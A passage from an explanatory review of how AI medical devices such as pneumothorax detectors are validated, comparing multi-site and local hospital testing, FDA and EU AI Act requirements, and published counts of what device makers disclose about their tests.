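They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, so the patients may not resemble those of the hospitals that later buy the model. Patients and practice also change, and a past result at a few hospitals can't account for later changes at hundreds of others. They add that some models shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. If a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would wonder how that was possible, given how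 much care differs among those cities.

That last argument is strong for models that use staff decisions, such as sepsis models that use test orders, but weaker for models that read images. A collapsed lung looks much the same in Palo Alto and Mumbai, so if a detector works in only one of them, the buyer has good reason to suspect a defect.

Youssef and colleagues also overstate what local validation can do when they write that it can assess a model's usefulness and fairness. Tests on stored records and silent trials can't measure usefulness, and a single hospital may have too few cases in some groups of patients to assess fairness.

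The main practical objection to local testing is the work it requires. If 500 hospitals each assembled an enriched sample of 276 films, radiologists would have to label 138,000 films to test one product, and start again after a major update. A multi-site test before sale needs far fewer films and can stop a poor product before any hospital buys it. Hospitals also tend to keep local test results private, so one that finds a serious fault may not warn the others. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that hospitals publish their results and share them with developers.

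Small hospitals would have the most difficulty. A hospital that takes 5,000 films a year, at 1% prevalence, sees about 50 cases. If it tests a model on all 50 and finds a sensitivity of 0.90, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Three similar hospitals could pool their cases and estimate the average sensitivity to within 5 points after a year, but they could not tell whether the model was worse at one of them.

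Under the first approach, the company must show that its product works before selling it. Much of the work and the blame could fall on hospitals under the second, though they did not build the model and may not know what data it was trained on. Sanayei and colleagues already describe the market as a "buyer beware" environment.

*From bedside to bench*, a 2026 review, says that external validation is essential for any tool used beyond the setting where it was developed, and that researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap* proposes matching the evidence to the intended use, so a model built for one institution might need only local tests, while a model meant for many needs tests at other institutions.

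Using both multi-site and local tests is more convincing than replacing one with the other. A multi-site test helps a regulator decide whether a product should be on sale. A hospital still needs a local test to choose its threshold and find faults specific to its own machines or records. If the multi-site results are good and consistent, the local test can be smaller, because it only has to detect a large failure.

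### Legal duties and voluntary advice

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In their August 2026 commentary, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues explain that this pathway does not require an independent prospective trial if the company can show equivalence by other means. They add that FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them.

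The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that companies describe where their test data came from and report results for relevant groups of patients. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind companies.

US law lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes to a device and how the company will test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it stays within the plan. The agency's final guidance, issued in December 2024, advises companies on what to include and allows for changes that differ between hospitals. A company could therefore include local tuning in its plan, but it is not required to.

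Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires companies to make sure that the data for their high-risk AI systems take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which the systems will be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. It does not require a test at every hospital. Hospitals that use these systems must monitor them and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

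These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's original timetable put AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in the later group, so the 2028 date probably applies to them. Meanwhile, companies still have to comply with the EU's existing medical device law.

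In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a major US hospital accreditor, published guidance on AI tools with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, to check it in their own setting and to monitor it afterwards. It is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation simply for not following it.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose stricter rules that would require retrospective tests on diverse data before clearance, then a prospective study of at least 500 patients, and finally a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes such as death or readmission. The fixed numbers are a weakness because, at a prevalence of 1%, 500 patients would include about five with the disease, far too few to measure sensitivity. A rule based on the number of cases at each hospital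 would be more useful.

### What newer counts of cleared devices measure

Researchers have continued to count what companies disclose about their tests, but they count different things.

| Study | Devices | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Yuba and Iwasaki | 45 US devices for triage, detection or diagnosis | 3 had prospective studies |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 US devices cleared up to 2023 | 127 gave the locations of test sites |
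| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 US devices cleared or approved up to 5 December 2025 | 34 had a linked registered trial |

*Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2022) also examined 12 devices approved in Japan and found no prospective studies among them. Its US list includes four pneumothorax triage products, which the FDA cleared between May 2019 and April 2020.

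| Product | Films in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPNX | 588 | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Critical Care Suite | 804 | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| Red Dot | 888 | 94.6% | 87.9% |
| AIMI-Triage CXR PTX | 300 | 92% | 90% |

Critical Care Suite missed about 16% of cases and Red Dot about 5%, but each company tested its product on its own films, so the difference may be due to the patients. A hospital could compare the products fairly by running all of them on the same local films.

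*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found site locations for 18.4% of its 691 devices, with a median of four sites among those devices. It found a sample size for only 46.7%, and the median was 300, the same as in the 2021 audit. The 2021 audit found the number of sites for about a third of its devices, but the difference does not prove that disclosure has become worse, because a summary can state the number of sites without their locations and the later study covers devices cleared since 1995.

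The 2026 count by Abulibdeh and colleagues needs the most caution. They took trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, searched for related publications and recorded what each trial measured. They found 34 devices with a linked trial, 12 with posted results and 3 whose trials had a patient-centred main outcome. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a linked trial. None of these figures shows how many hospitals took part in testing a device.

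The commentary's abstract calls the 34 trials prospective, but its table lists four of them as retrospective. The method also misses unregistered studies, trials that the FDA summary does not mention and tests that companies have kept private. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* shows that these omissions can matter. It found 53 devices with at least some prospectively collected data among 691, while the commentary found only 34 with a linked trial in a list almost twice as long. The claim in the commentary's title that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes" is therefore stronger than the evidence, because the researchers may have missed others.

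Even so, the count is evidence of how little a buyer can easily find. A hospital that looks up a radiology device in the FDA's records will almost never find a reference to a registered trial.

Future counts may rely on language models to read the summaries. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* tested this on the 130 devices from the 2021 audit. The software's answers matched the human reviewers' on whether a study was prospective for 97% of devices, on whether it was multi-site for 86%, and on the number of sites for 82%. It correctly labelled 90% of the multi-site devices but also labelled 15% of the others as multi-site. At those rates it would count about 47 multi-site devices where the audit found 37. On a further 78 devices, human reviewers agreed with one another about 91% of the time.
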